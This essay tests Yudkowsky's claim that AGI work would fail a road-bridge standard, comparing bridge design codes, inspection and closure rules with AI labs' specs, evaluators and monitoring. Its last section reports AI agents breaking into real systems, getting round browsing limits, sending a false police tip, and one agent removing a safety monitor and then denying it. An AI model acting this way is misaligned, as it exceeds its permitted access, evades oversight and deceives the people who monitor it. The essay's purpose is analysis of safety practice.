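# Yudkowsky's Bridge Analogy: Would AGI Development Be Shut Down Under the Standards for a Road Bridge?

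## What Yudkowsky wrote and how the comparison has been used

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American researcher and writer who has worked since 2001 on what is now called AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its makers and the public intend. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and is probably the best-known proponent of the view that AI smarter than people would kill everyone. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. In it, he compared developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, with engineering a road bridge.

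Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider put the number of signatories at 1,125, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter described the risks of AI that could compete with people, while he feared the smarter-than-human AI that would come after.

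About halfway through the essay, Yudkowsky writes that if people held AGI work to "the lesser standards of engineering rigor that apply to a bridge", one "meant to carry a couple of thousand cars", then "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow."

Short versions of the sentence drop the word "lesser", which makes it read like a proposal to regulate AI as if it were a bridge. Just before that sentence, Yudkowsky had called getting anything right on the first critical try "an extraordinary ask, in science and in engineering", and he thinks AGI needs rigor to match. He thinks a bridge needs less, and he complains that the field does not meet even that lower standard.

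He is ranking rigor here, though, not how good the result has to be. He asks for a far less safe result from AI than any engineer asks of a bridge. In the essay, he explicitly sets perfect safety aside and settles for not killing literally everyone. *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, describes the basic challenge as obtaining "a significant chance of there being any survivors". He calls for rigor because he thinks even this modest result has to be achieved on the first try.

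The phrase "first critical try" means the first time an AI is powerful enough that people could not survive a failure and correct it. Developers may have built and repaired hundreds of weaker systems by then, but none of those count as critical tries. Yudkowsky expects the lessons from weaker systems to carry over poorly, because an AI able to overpower people differs in important ways from one that is not. He also doubts that anyone will recognize the moment, and can imagine that a laboratory "would cross critical lines without noticing". Critics reject the premise that there is a single such moment.

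### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not lay the argument out formally. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers must get smarter-than-human AI right on the first critical try, because a failure kills everyone who might have learned from it.
2. Getting anything right on the first critical try is extraordinarily hard, and demands more rigor than a road bridge does.
3. Work on AGI does not meet even the standard of rigor for a road bridge.
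4. Authorities stop work that fails that standard.
5. So authorities who applied the standard to AGI would stop the entire field.

The conclusion needs only steps 3 and 4. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to show that the bridge standard is a fair minimum. Without them, a critic could agree that AGI would fail a bridge inspection but see no reason for concern, since many harmless things would fail one too.

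Yudkowsky supports these steps very unevenly, with the most argument for step 1. He likens humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing the chess program Stockfish 15, and he describes how such an AI might get out of its computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He gives no cases for step 2 and relies on the reader's general sense of how engineering goes.

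He does offer evidence for step 3, though none of it concerns bridges. He wrote that current systems are "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" and that nobody can calculate in advance which abilities will appear when. He also wrote that OpenAI openly intended to have some future AI do the alignment work, and that DeepMind had no plan at all. These are reasons to think that AI developers lacked both understanding and a plan in 2023. Whether they also fell short of the standard for a bridge builder depends on what that standard requires, which he took as known.

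Yudkowsky assumed step 4 without arguing for it. He names no inspector, code or statute in the sentence, and "tomorrow" is plainly rhetorical. When a bridge design fails its checks, only that bridge is stopped, and bridge engineering continues. The comparison extends to "the entire field" only if every AGI project would fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky believes they all would, because he thinks nobody has the needed understanding, but the bridge comparison doesn't establish that.

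### What readers took from the essay

Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would be lowered over time and no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should enforce it by international agreement and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" even at some risk of nuclear exchange.

Public reaction centered on the airstrike passage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good by careful calculation, one reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* took it as a call for pre-emptive military strikes, even against nuclear powers, and as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism. Yudkowsky answered such critics in two addenda, neither of which mentions the bridge comparison. On 30 March he distinguished the lawful force that backs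 every law and treaty from what people ordinarily mean by violence. The next day he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and said he wanted states to accept the risk that another country would retaliate.

There are few documented cases of journalists, campaigners or officials quoting the bridge sentence. Business Insider led with the words "shut it all down". The essay came up in a question at a White House press briefing, but no official seems to have used the bridge comparison. One early selection of excerpts, posted online for discussion, omitted the bridge sentence, stopping at the end of the preceding paragraph and resuming after the comparison.

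The wider idea, that AGI developers should answer to the standards of serious engineering, has been taken up more often. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* is a later example by a physicist who worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The physicist was answering a critic who had used the standards of such engineering to fault the people who warn of extinction. The reply is that the criticism has some truth to it but should be aimed at OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI, which is close to Yudkowsky's step 3. The physicist had seen high-reliability work up close but admits to not being an expert in it.

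### Earlier and later versions

The idea behind the sentence predates the bridge analogy. In a 2015 statement of its research approach, MIRI held that for a superintelligent system "trial and error alone won't cut it", and that testing is essential but not sufficient. Its example was a 2002 experiment in which two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits did not use the capacitors, the usual component for the job. Instead, it used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have been useless on another board with no computer near it. If the researchers had tested on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would never have seen the problem, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

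The experiment shows that a search process can satisfy a test in a way its designers did not foresee. MIRI infers that this problem grows with the power of the search. The inference is plausible, but a single circuit is only limited evidence for it.

MIRI also proposed a rough test of whether a field understands its problem, which is whether anyone could write a program to solve it given unlimited computing power. For chess the answer has been yes since 1950, when Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, decades before a computer beat the world champion. MIRI's answer was no for a machine that reliably pursues a simple goal in the real world, such as making as much diamond as possible. MIRI claimed that people would need this kind of theoretical understanding to trust the result, not to build a capable system. Developers have since built systems that write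 software and prove theorems without it.

Two years later, Yudkowsky turned from theory to organizations. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017, lists what a responsible project would need: trustworthy command, the ability to keep its research closed, strong security, a commitment to the common good, enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and what he called an alignment mindset. He graded each on a scale from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent". The entry on mindset is the closest to ordinary engineering practice. An adequate project has written down the assumptions its safety depends on and monitors whether they are true, and its technical lead has the authority to make sure the safety work gets done. He judged that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had left "the basement" on this point. These grades are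 one person's judgment, and by his own account, reaching adequacy on mindset more or less required trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, whereas a bridge code exists so that nobody has to depend on one person's judgment in that way.

In a six-minute TED talk in 2023, Yudkowsky made the same complaint without the bridge analogy. He said he knew of no engineering plan for survival solid enough to criticize, but granted that alignment was probably solvable with unlimited time and unlimited retries, which science usually gets.

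Yudkowsky and Soares gave the fullest worked example in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its tenth chapter discusses nuclear reactors, and an online supplement to that chapter, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

The experiment looked scandalous. Fermi's team had stacked 45,000 graphite blocks, about 5 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of Chicago. High school dropouts waiting for the draft did the stacking. The pile had no containment building, and the control rod that Fermi ordered out that day was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. The physicist hosting the work had avoided asking the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse.

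Fermi did have a theory. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The pile's behavior depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The pile is only warm when this factor is below 1, but its activity grows exponentially when the factor is above 1. Slightly above 1, the growth is slow because the chain reaction still depends on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. At about 0.65 percent above 1, the reaction can sustain itself without them and grows faster than anyone can respond.

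Fermi took the factor to 1.0006, roughly a tenth of the way into that margin. He announced beforehand which pull of the rod would make the radioactivity climb without leveling off. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, and then he shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding averted the disaster, and that "safety theater" would not have. They acknowledge that Fermi's understanding was incomplete. The Castle Bravo bomb test produced three times the expected yield because the weapon's designers had assumed that one form of lithium was inert, and a comparable surprise in 1942 might have made part of Chicago uninhabitable. It would not have ended the species, so they leave open whether Fermi was right to go ahead.

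The story fits a little awkwardly with the bridge sentence, because an inspector who held the pile to the visible standards of civil engineering would have closed it immediately. The two authors therefore seem to use "rigor" to mean mainly the ability to say in advance what a thing will do and at what point it will fail, rather than compliance with a code. Fermi had that ability for his pile and a competent designer has it for a bridge, but the two authors think nobody has anything close to it for AI. The pile also counts against step 4, because fear of a German atomic bomb led the work to go ahead in a form that peacetime authorities would surely have stopped.

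### The other bridge comparison

Some AI researchers use bridges to make a different point, that safety is part of ordinary engineering, without discussing a shutdown. Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, introduced a podcast interview by remarking that nobody who builds a bridge leaves its safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", because keeping it up is the job. In the interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, attributes the remark to someone whose name he can't remember, and Kohli, who then led DeepMind's team for safe and robust AI, replies, "Yeah, absolutely." Kohli himself compared safety work to a seatbelt, which hardly matters on a drive of one kilometer but makes the wearer more likely to complete a drive around the world. He used the comparison to argue that safety work does not hold back progress.

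Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had made the same point in the mid-2010s. He wrote that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, they just talk about building bridges. The podcast's introduction credits him only with a related suggestion, that it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research". He also argued for this view in the January 2015 open letter he drafted, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable (reported in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015). In a set of lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he used nuclear fusion as the comparison, saying that safety should be intrinsic to AI "just as containment is a part of fusion research". On the same slide he wrote, "The goal is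 not to stop AI research".

On *Episode 40* of the unSILOed Podcast, Russell brought up bridges again, this time to contrast them with AI. He said bridges "don't think and participate and act in our democracy", whereas some AI systems may be starting to do so.

Kohli and Yudkowsky both put safety at the center of the work but draw opposite conclusions from it. Kohli expects ordinary good engineering to provide much of the safety needed, while Yudkowsky thinks engineering cannot yet do so. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on Kohli's interview in a later episode, took a position between theirs. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) contains the transcript, in which Christiano agrees that making systems do what people want is closely linked to making them more capable. But he separates failures that make a product useless, which companies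 will fix because they must, from failures that could throw civilization off course. He worries about a system that understands what people want but is not trying to help them get it. Such a system might sell well for years. The two kinds of failure mostly coincide in a bridge, because a bridge that falls down is useless, and this is much of the reason the "not falling down" remark is persuasive.

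Kohli himself pointed to another limit of the comparison. He told Wiblin that an engineer can only verify a system against a specification, which states what the system must do and under which conditions. He said nobody yet knows what language to write that specification in for a system that can in principle take on any problem.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses bridge building more practically, as a source of methods. In its example, a designer simulates a steel bridge under many plausible sets of conditions, requires the force on every part of every beam to stay below a threshold in all of them, and then adds a safety factor of 3. Records of past conditions help in choosing this factor, but they cannot settle how likely future extremes are, and the paper expects feedback loops in an AGI that learns from people to be even less tractable. According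 to the paper, society does not leave the designer to choose the number alone, but places the designer inside a "safety culture".

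## What a road bridge has to satisfy

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the design code for American highway bridges, the *LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*. LRFD stands for load and resistance factor design, where "load" means any force acting on the bridge and "resistance" means its strength. Federal rules make the code binding on the National Highway System, which includes the interstates and other main roads. State law governs the design of other bridges, which could include one for a couple of thousand cars, but states use the AASHTO code for those too. California has applied it to all new bridge designs since 2006.

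### From loads to margins

The designer starts from a written list of what the bridge must withstand. The California transportation department's *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) sorts the list into four "limit states", conditions past which a bridge no longer meets its design requirements. Under regular traffic, the bridge must not sag or crack too much. Repeated truck crossings must not make cracks grow until something breaks. The bridge must be strong enough for the heaviest combinations of load that are statistically likely during its life. And it has to survive an earthquake, a flood or a collision with a ship, though engineers accept that such an event may bend it permanently.

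The designer then calculates how much force each member (a girder, a beam, a column) will carry and how much it can resist. This is possible because materials behave predictably and laboratories have loaded many members until they failed. This part of bridge design is closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean by rigor, since the designer can predict the load at which a girder should fail before it is built.

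The code sets the safety margin rather than leaving it to the designer. It requires the designer to multiply the weight of the bridge's own components by 1.25, the weight of asphalt and utilities by 1.5, and the traffic load by 1.75. Traffic gets the largest factor because it is the hardest to predict. A further factor usually reduces the calculated strength, in case a member is undersized, its material is weak or the calculation is slightly wrong. Suppose the structure's weight and the traffic each put 100 units of bending on a girder. The girder must then resist 125 + 175 = 300 units, and if the strength factor is 0.9, its calculated strength must be at least 333.

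A licensed engineer takes legal responsibility for the design. Caltrans makes public safety that engineer's primary responsibility and ranks economics and appearance below it.

### What a reliability index of 3.5 means

Designers don't normally calculate the probability that their bridge will fail. The code writers did that work in advance, choosing factors that would bring typical designs close to a target reliability index, a number that corresponds to an accepted probability of failure. Since nobody knows the load on a girder or its strength exactly, they treated each as a range of values around an average. The index, written β, is the gap between the two averages divided by their combined spread:

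β = (R − Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

R is the average strength, Q is the average effect of the load, and the two σ terms are their standard deviations. For example, a girder might have an average strength of 450 units and an average load effect of 240, with standard deviations of 48 and 36. The gap between the averages is 210 and the combined spread is √(48² + 36²) = 60, so the index is 3.5. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the load effect will exceed the strength about 2 times in 10,000.

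AASHTO (2010) sets a target reliability index of 3.5 for its basic strength check, which corresponds to a 2 in 10,000 probability of failure over a design life of 75 years. Dividing by 75 gives roughly 2.7 in a million per year, which corresponds to an index of 4.6. The same level of safety therefore has a different index depending on the period used.

These figures are for single members, not whole bridges. The engineer Dennis Mertz explained the difference in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), written after the collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis. Code writers had plenty of data on how members fail, but very little on how whole bridges do. In a bridge with several parallel girders, an overloaded girder softens before it breaks, and the concrete deck transfers part of that girder's load to the others. The chance that the whole bridge fails is then well below 2 in 10,000. This works only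 if the members give way gradually and others can carry the load. Some steel bridges have tension members whose failure could bring down a span, and inspectors have to examine those from within arm's reach.

The code writers based the target of 3.5 on past practice, not on how much risk the public should bear. They took about 200 representative bridges from around the country, used them to build a simulated set of 175, and calculated the index for each. The results varied widely, but 3.5 was representative of past practice, which had produced very few failures. Mertz reported that some existing short-span bridges had member failure rates as high as 6 in 100 and that engineers did not consider them unsafe. He called the resulting level of safety "still relatively subjective".

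Under the code, new designs cluster tightly around the target, whereas older ones were scattered. AASHTO can also raise or lower the target and recalculate the factors to match. But the code is not based on a theory of acceptable risk, and its target was available only because thousands of bridges had already stood for decades.

### Inspection, weight limits and closure

Inspectors keep checking a bridge for as long as it is in use. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Inspection procedures*, requires a team to inspect a new bridge within three months of opening. After that, routine inspections generally take place at least every 24 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges* (2026), though states can get approval to extend the interval to 48 months for some bridges. Someone other than the original author must review the inspection reports and calculations.

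Inspectors look at condition, but the decision to restrict a bridge depends mostly on its load rating, a calculation of how much weight it can safely carry. A registered professional engineer is responsible for the rating, which is due within three months of the first inspection and again after any significant change, such as corrosion or heavier traffic. The Federal Highway Administration distinguishes two levels. The inventory rating is the truck weight a bridge can carry regularly, and the operating rating is the most it may carry at all. In the agency's example, a county bridge passes at both levels because its inventory rating is 38 tons and its operating rating is 64 tons for a type of truck that may legally weigh 36 tons.

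If the operating rating falls below the legal truck weight, the owner must restrict trucks, usually by posting a weight limit. The owner has at most 30 days to put up the signs. Mertz estimated a member failure rate of 6 in 1,000 at the operating level, 30 times the target for a new design. Engineers therefore accept a much smaller safety margin on an old bridge than on a new design.

Each state or other responsible authority must write its own criteria for closing bridges and immediately close any bridge that meets them. All of them must close a bridge that cannot carry 3 tons, roughly the weight of a heavy pickup truck. If inspectors find a problem serious enough to close even part of a bridge on the National Highway System, the state must notify the Federal Highway Administration within 24 hours and then report on the problem every month until it is resolved.

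### Does failing the standard mean closure?

Yudkowsky's sentence assumes that it does. The example that best supports him is the Washington Bridge, which carried westbound Interstate 195 over the Seekonk River in Providence, Rhode Island. Crump (2025), in *This Bridge's Bizarre Design Nearly Caused It To Collapse*, describes what happened. Some of the bridge's main beams balanced on their piers like seesaws with unequal loads, and steel tie-down rods kept them from tipping. In December 2023, an engineer working on a project to widen the bridge noticed that some of the rods had snapped. A detailed inspection three days later found that half of the unbalanced beams at two piers were not working as designed, and the state closed the bridge that day.

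The state first planned to repair the bridge. Further tests found soft concrete and corroded steel cables inside the beams, and engineers calculated that the beams met the code's minimum only with no traffic on them. They also found that a beam could fail without visible cracks appearing first. The state chose to demolish the bridge despite more than a year of disrupted traffic, and it sued 13 companies, including some that had inspected the bridge.

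The closure shows that officials will shut a busy road within hours once they know it is unsafe. But inspectors had passed the bridge in July 2023, although they rated it poor. Concrete hid many of the rods, and neighboring girders hid the ends of the cables, so nobody knows how long people had been driving over broken rods.

A "poor" rating doesn't close a bridge by itself. Inspectors score the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports below from 0 to 9, and a score of 4 or less on any of them makes the bridge poor. In June 2025 the United States had 41,685 poor bridges out of 624,193, or 6.7 percent. About 3,600 bridges were closed that year, while some 62,000 had weight limits. The number of poor bridges still open is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because the rating describes condition, and a bridge in poor condition may still be able to carry its traffic.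 But weight limits outnumber closures by about 17 to 1, which suggests that the usual response to a bridge that falls short is to restrict its use.

Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge is a much better counterexample. On 26 March 2024 the containership Dali lost power and struck one of the bridge's main piers, and the bridge collapsed. Police had stopped traffic just in time, but six members of a road crew died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, then did a calculation that the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done.

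AASHTO had published the method in 1991. It estimates the annual frequency of collapse, the chance per year that a ship brings the bridge down, by multiplying five numbers for each pier and type of ship:

- how many such ships pass in a year
- the probability that one goes off course
- the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier
- the probability that the hit causes a collapse
- a factor for anything in the water that shields the pier

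The engineer adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, which is 1 in 10,000 per year for a critical bridge and 1 in 1,000 for a typical one. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) reports a total of 0.002921, or about 1 in 340 per year, for the Key Bridge, a critical bridge. That is 29 times the threshold for critical bridges and almost three times the threshold for typical ones. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for 98 percent of the total.

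Even the accepted ship-strike risk of 1 in 10,000 per year is about 37 times the 2.7 in a million for strength under traffic. AASHTO warns against comparing such figures directly, and here the first is for the loss of a whole bridge while the second is for a single overloaded member. Still, the bridge standard is not one very small number that covers every way a bridge can fall.

The Key Bridge had not failed any test its owner was required to run. Its designers followed a 1969 code that did not mention ship collisions, and the 1991 method is required only for new bridges. AASHTO recommended it for older ones, but the only assessment the Federal Highway Administration can require for existing bridges is of how much traffic load they can carry. Inspectors found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023 and recorded its pier protection as in place and working. Maryland's governor,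 Wes Moore, replied to the NTSB that the bridge had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse*.

Moore and the NTSB can both be right. Inspectors checked the bridge against its original design, but ships had since grown larger. In 1980 a containership with about a tenth of the Dali's displacement hit the same pier, and the fenders stopped it. The NTSB's final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), names the lack of countermeasures as a contributing cause of the collapse and concludes that an assessment could have led the owner to add some.

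The NTSB also identified 68 other bridges with no assessment based on recent ship traffic. It asked their owners to calculate the risk and to draw up a plan for reducing it if a bridge was above the threshold. It did not ask them to close any bridge in the meantime. By 25 November 2025, owners had reported 22 bridges below the threshold and 14 above it, with 32 still in progress. Those above it included both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge, which has the same owner as the Key Bridge. The Mackinac Bridge in Michigan came out below the threshold in July 2026, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $100 million to $150 million per bridge for protecting two Delaware River bridges against ships.

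Owners must close a bridge when its condition or remaining strength meets the criteria for closing. If the bridge only fails to carry the legal truck weight, they usually post a weight limit instead. An existing bridge that exceeds the accepted risk from a rare event usually stays open with a plan to address the risk. Designers of a new bridge have less leeway because they must meet the threshold before anyone drives on it. Yudkowsky's assumption is much more likely to hold for a bridge that has not yet opened than for one already in service, so his conclusion depends partly on whether AGI development is more like a new bridge or an existing one.

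An ordinary road bridge has to satisfy six requirements:

1. A written specification of the loads and conditions it must withstand.
2. A model that predicts its strength from its materials and members.
3. Safety margins that a design code sets, so that the designer doesn't choose them.
4. Independent checking, and a licensed engineer who is responsible for the result.
5. Inspection for as long as it is in use.
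6. An authority with the power to restrict or close it.

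## How AI development measures up on the same points

When Yudkowsky's essay appeared in March 2023, no leading AI company had published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. By late 2026 the biggest American developers had published such frameworks and long documents on how their models should behave, and Anthropic had outside evaluators working in its offices. These developers have now done something about each of the six bridge requirements, though often not what a bridge code requires.

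### Specification

The closest thing OpenAI has to a specification is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the 29 October 2026 version, which groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec are quite precise. Every instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. Users can change defaults such as tone but cannot override the top-level rules. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of these rules, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. A new section of the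 Spec requires the model to support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution that describes how its Claude models should act and why. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document consists mostly of rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

Neither company has anything like a bridge designer's list of loads and conditions, and OpenAI doubts that training could ever cover every situation. A new bridge has to meet its specification before it opens, whereas OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what the models do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the October version came out, OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

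OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and unusual cases turn up only when millions of people use a model. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. When the conditions of use differ from the test conditions, engineers call it a distribution shift. How much a shift matters depends on whether anyone can predict what the model will do after it.

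### Predictive understanding

AI developers cannot calculate a new model's behavior in advance the way a bridge designer can calculate a girder's strength. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He was hopeful that researchers would succeed at interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

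According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved toward work likely to help with safety now or within 18 months, partly because it increasingly has to investigate misbehavior that has already happened. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This account from inside a leading developer is fairly close to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody has the needed understanding.

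*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to raise its scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, to simulated multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours.

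So some fixes do generalize, and developers can find them quickly. Bridge engineers learned much of what they know in a similar way, by loading structural members until they failed. But the agents needed benchmarks that already measured each failure. The researchers had to test the larger models to find out whether the fixes still worked, whereas a structural engineer can usually calculate how a girder 4.7 times longer will behave. The experiment also gives little guidance on failures that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones Yudkowsky worries about most.

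### Margins

AI companies set something like safety margins in their published frontier safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. For example, a framework might name the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon and require stronger safeguards once a model comes close to it. None of the 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stated an accepted probability of catastrophe, so they had no counterpart to the target reliability index of 3.5 used for bridges.

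Without such a number, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The Key Bridge's calculated risk, by contrast, was 29 times its threshold, and anyone can check the traffic counts and probabilities behind that figure.

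Companies also choose the thresholds themselves. In February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was demanding and had a clear test, but the test compares one group of attackers with another and does not specify how many successful attacks would be acceptable.

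### Independent checking

Independent checking has changed more in 2026 than any other item on the list. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people, with company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though Anthropic can require redactions.

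Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

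In November OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

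Gyges's strongest point is about authority. A bridge owner cannot refuse an inspection, but METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. That does not make METR's findings wrong, and its disagreement over the early warning threshold suggests that it is willing to contradict Anthropic.

### Inspection in use

AI companies watch their models far more often than anyone inspects a bridge, but they have still missed problems for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability, all built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

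Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious. A Claude model did most of the inspecting of other Claude models because no human team could have read that many transcripts.

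The configuration error was an ordinary security failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also cites two problems in the models themselves as causes: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false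 tip* (2026), Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

Bridge inspectors also miss things, such as the snapped rods in the Washington Bridge, but a model can interfere with its inspection. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Developers also rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Lindsey expects that reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

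### Power to restrict or close

Companies do sometimes stop their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. After the incidents on real websites, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its safeguards.

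Both decisions look like normal bridge practice. OpenAI's was like not opening a bridge that had failed its checks, and Anthropic's was like posting a weight limit. The decisions are some evidence that failing a standard leads to a halt, but only for one model or activity at a time, and nothing like a shutdown of the whole field followed. The companies also made these decisions about their own products, under rules they can change.

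According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed more broadly that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. A bridge's weight limit works because everyone can measure tons. The suggested unit for AI is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

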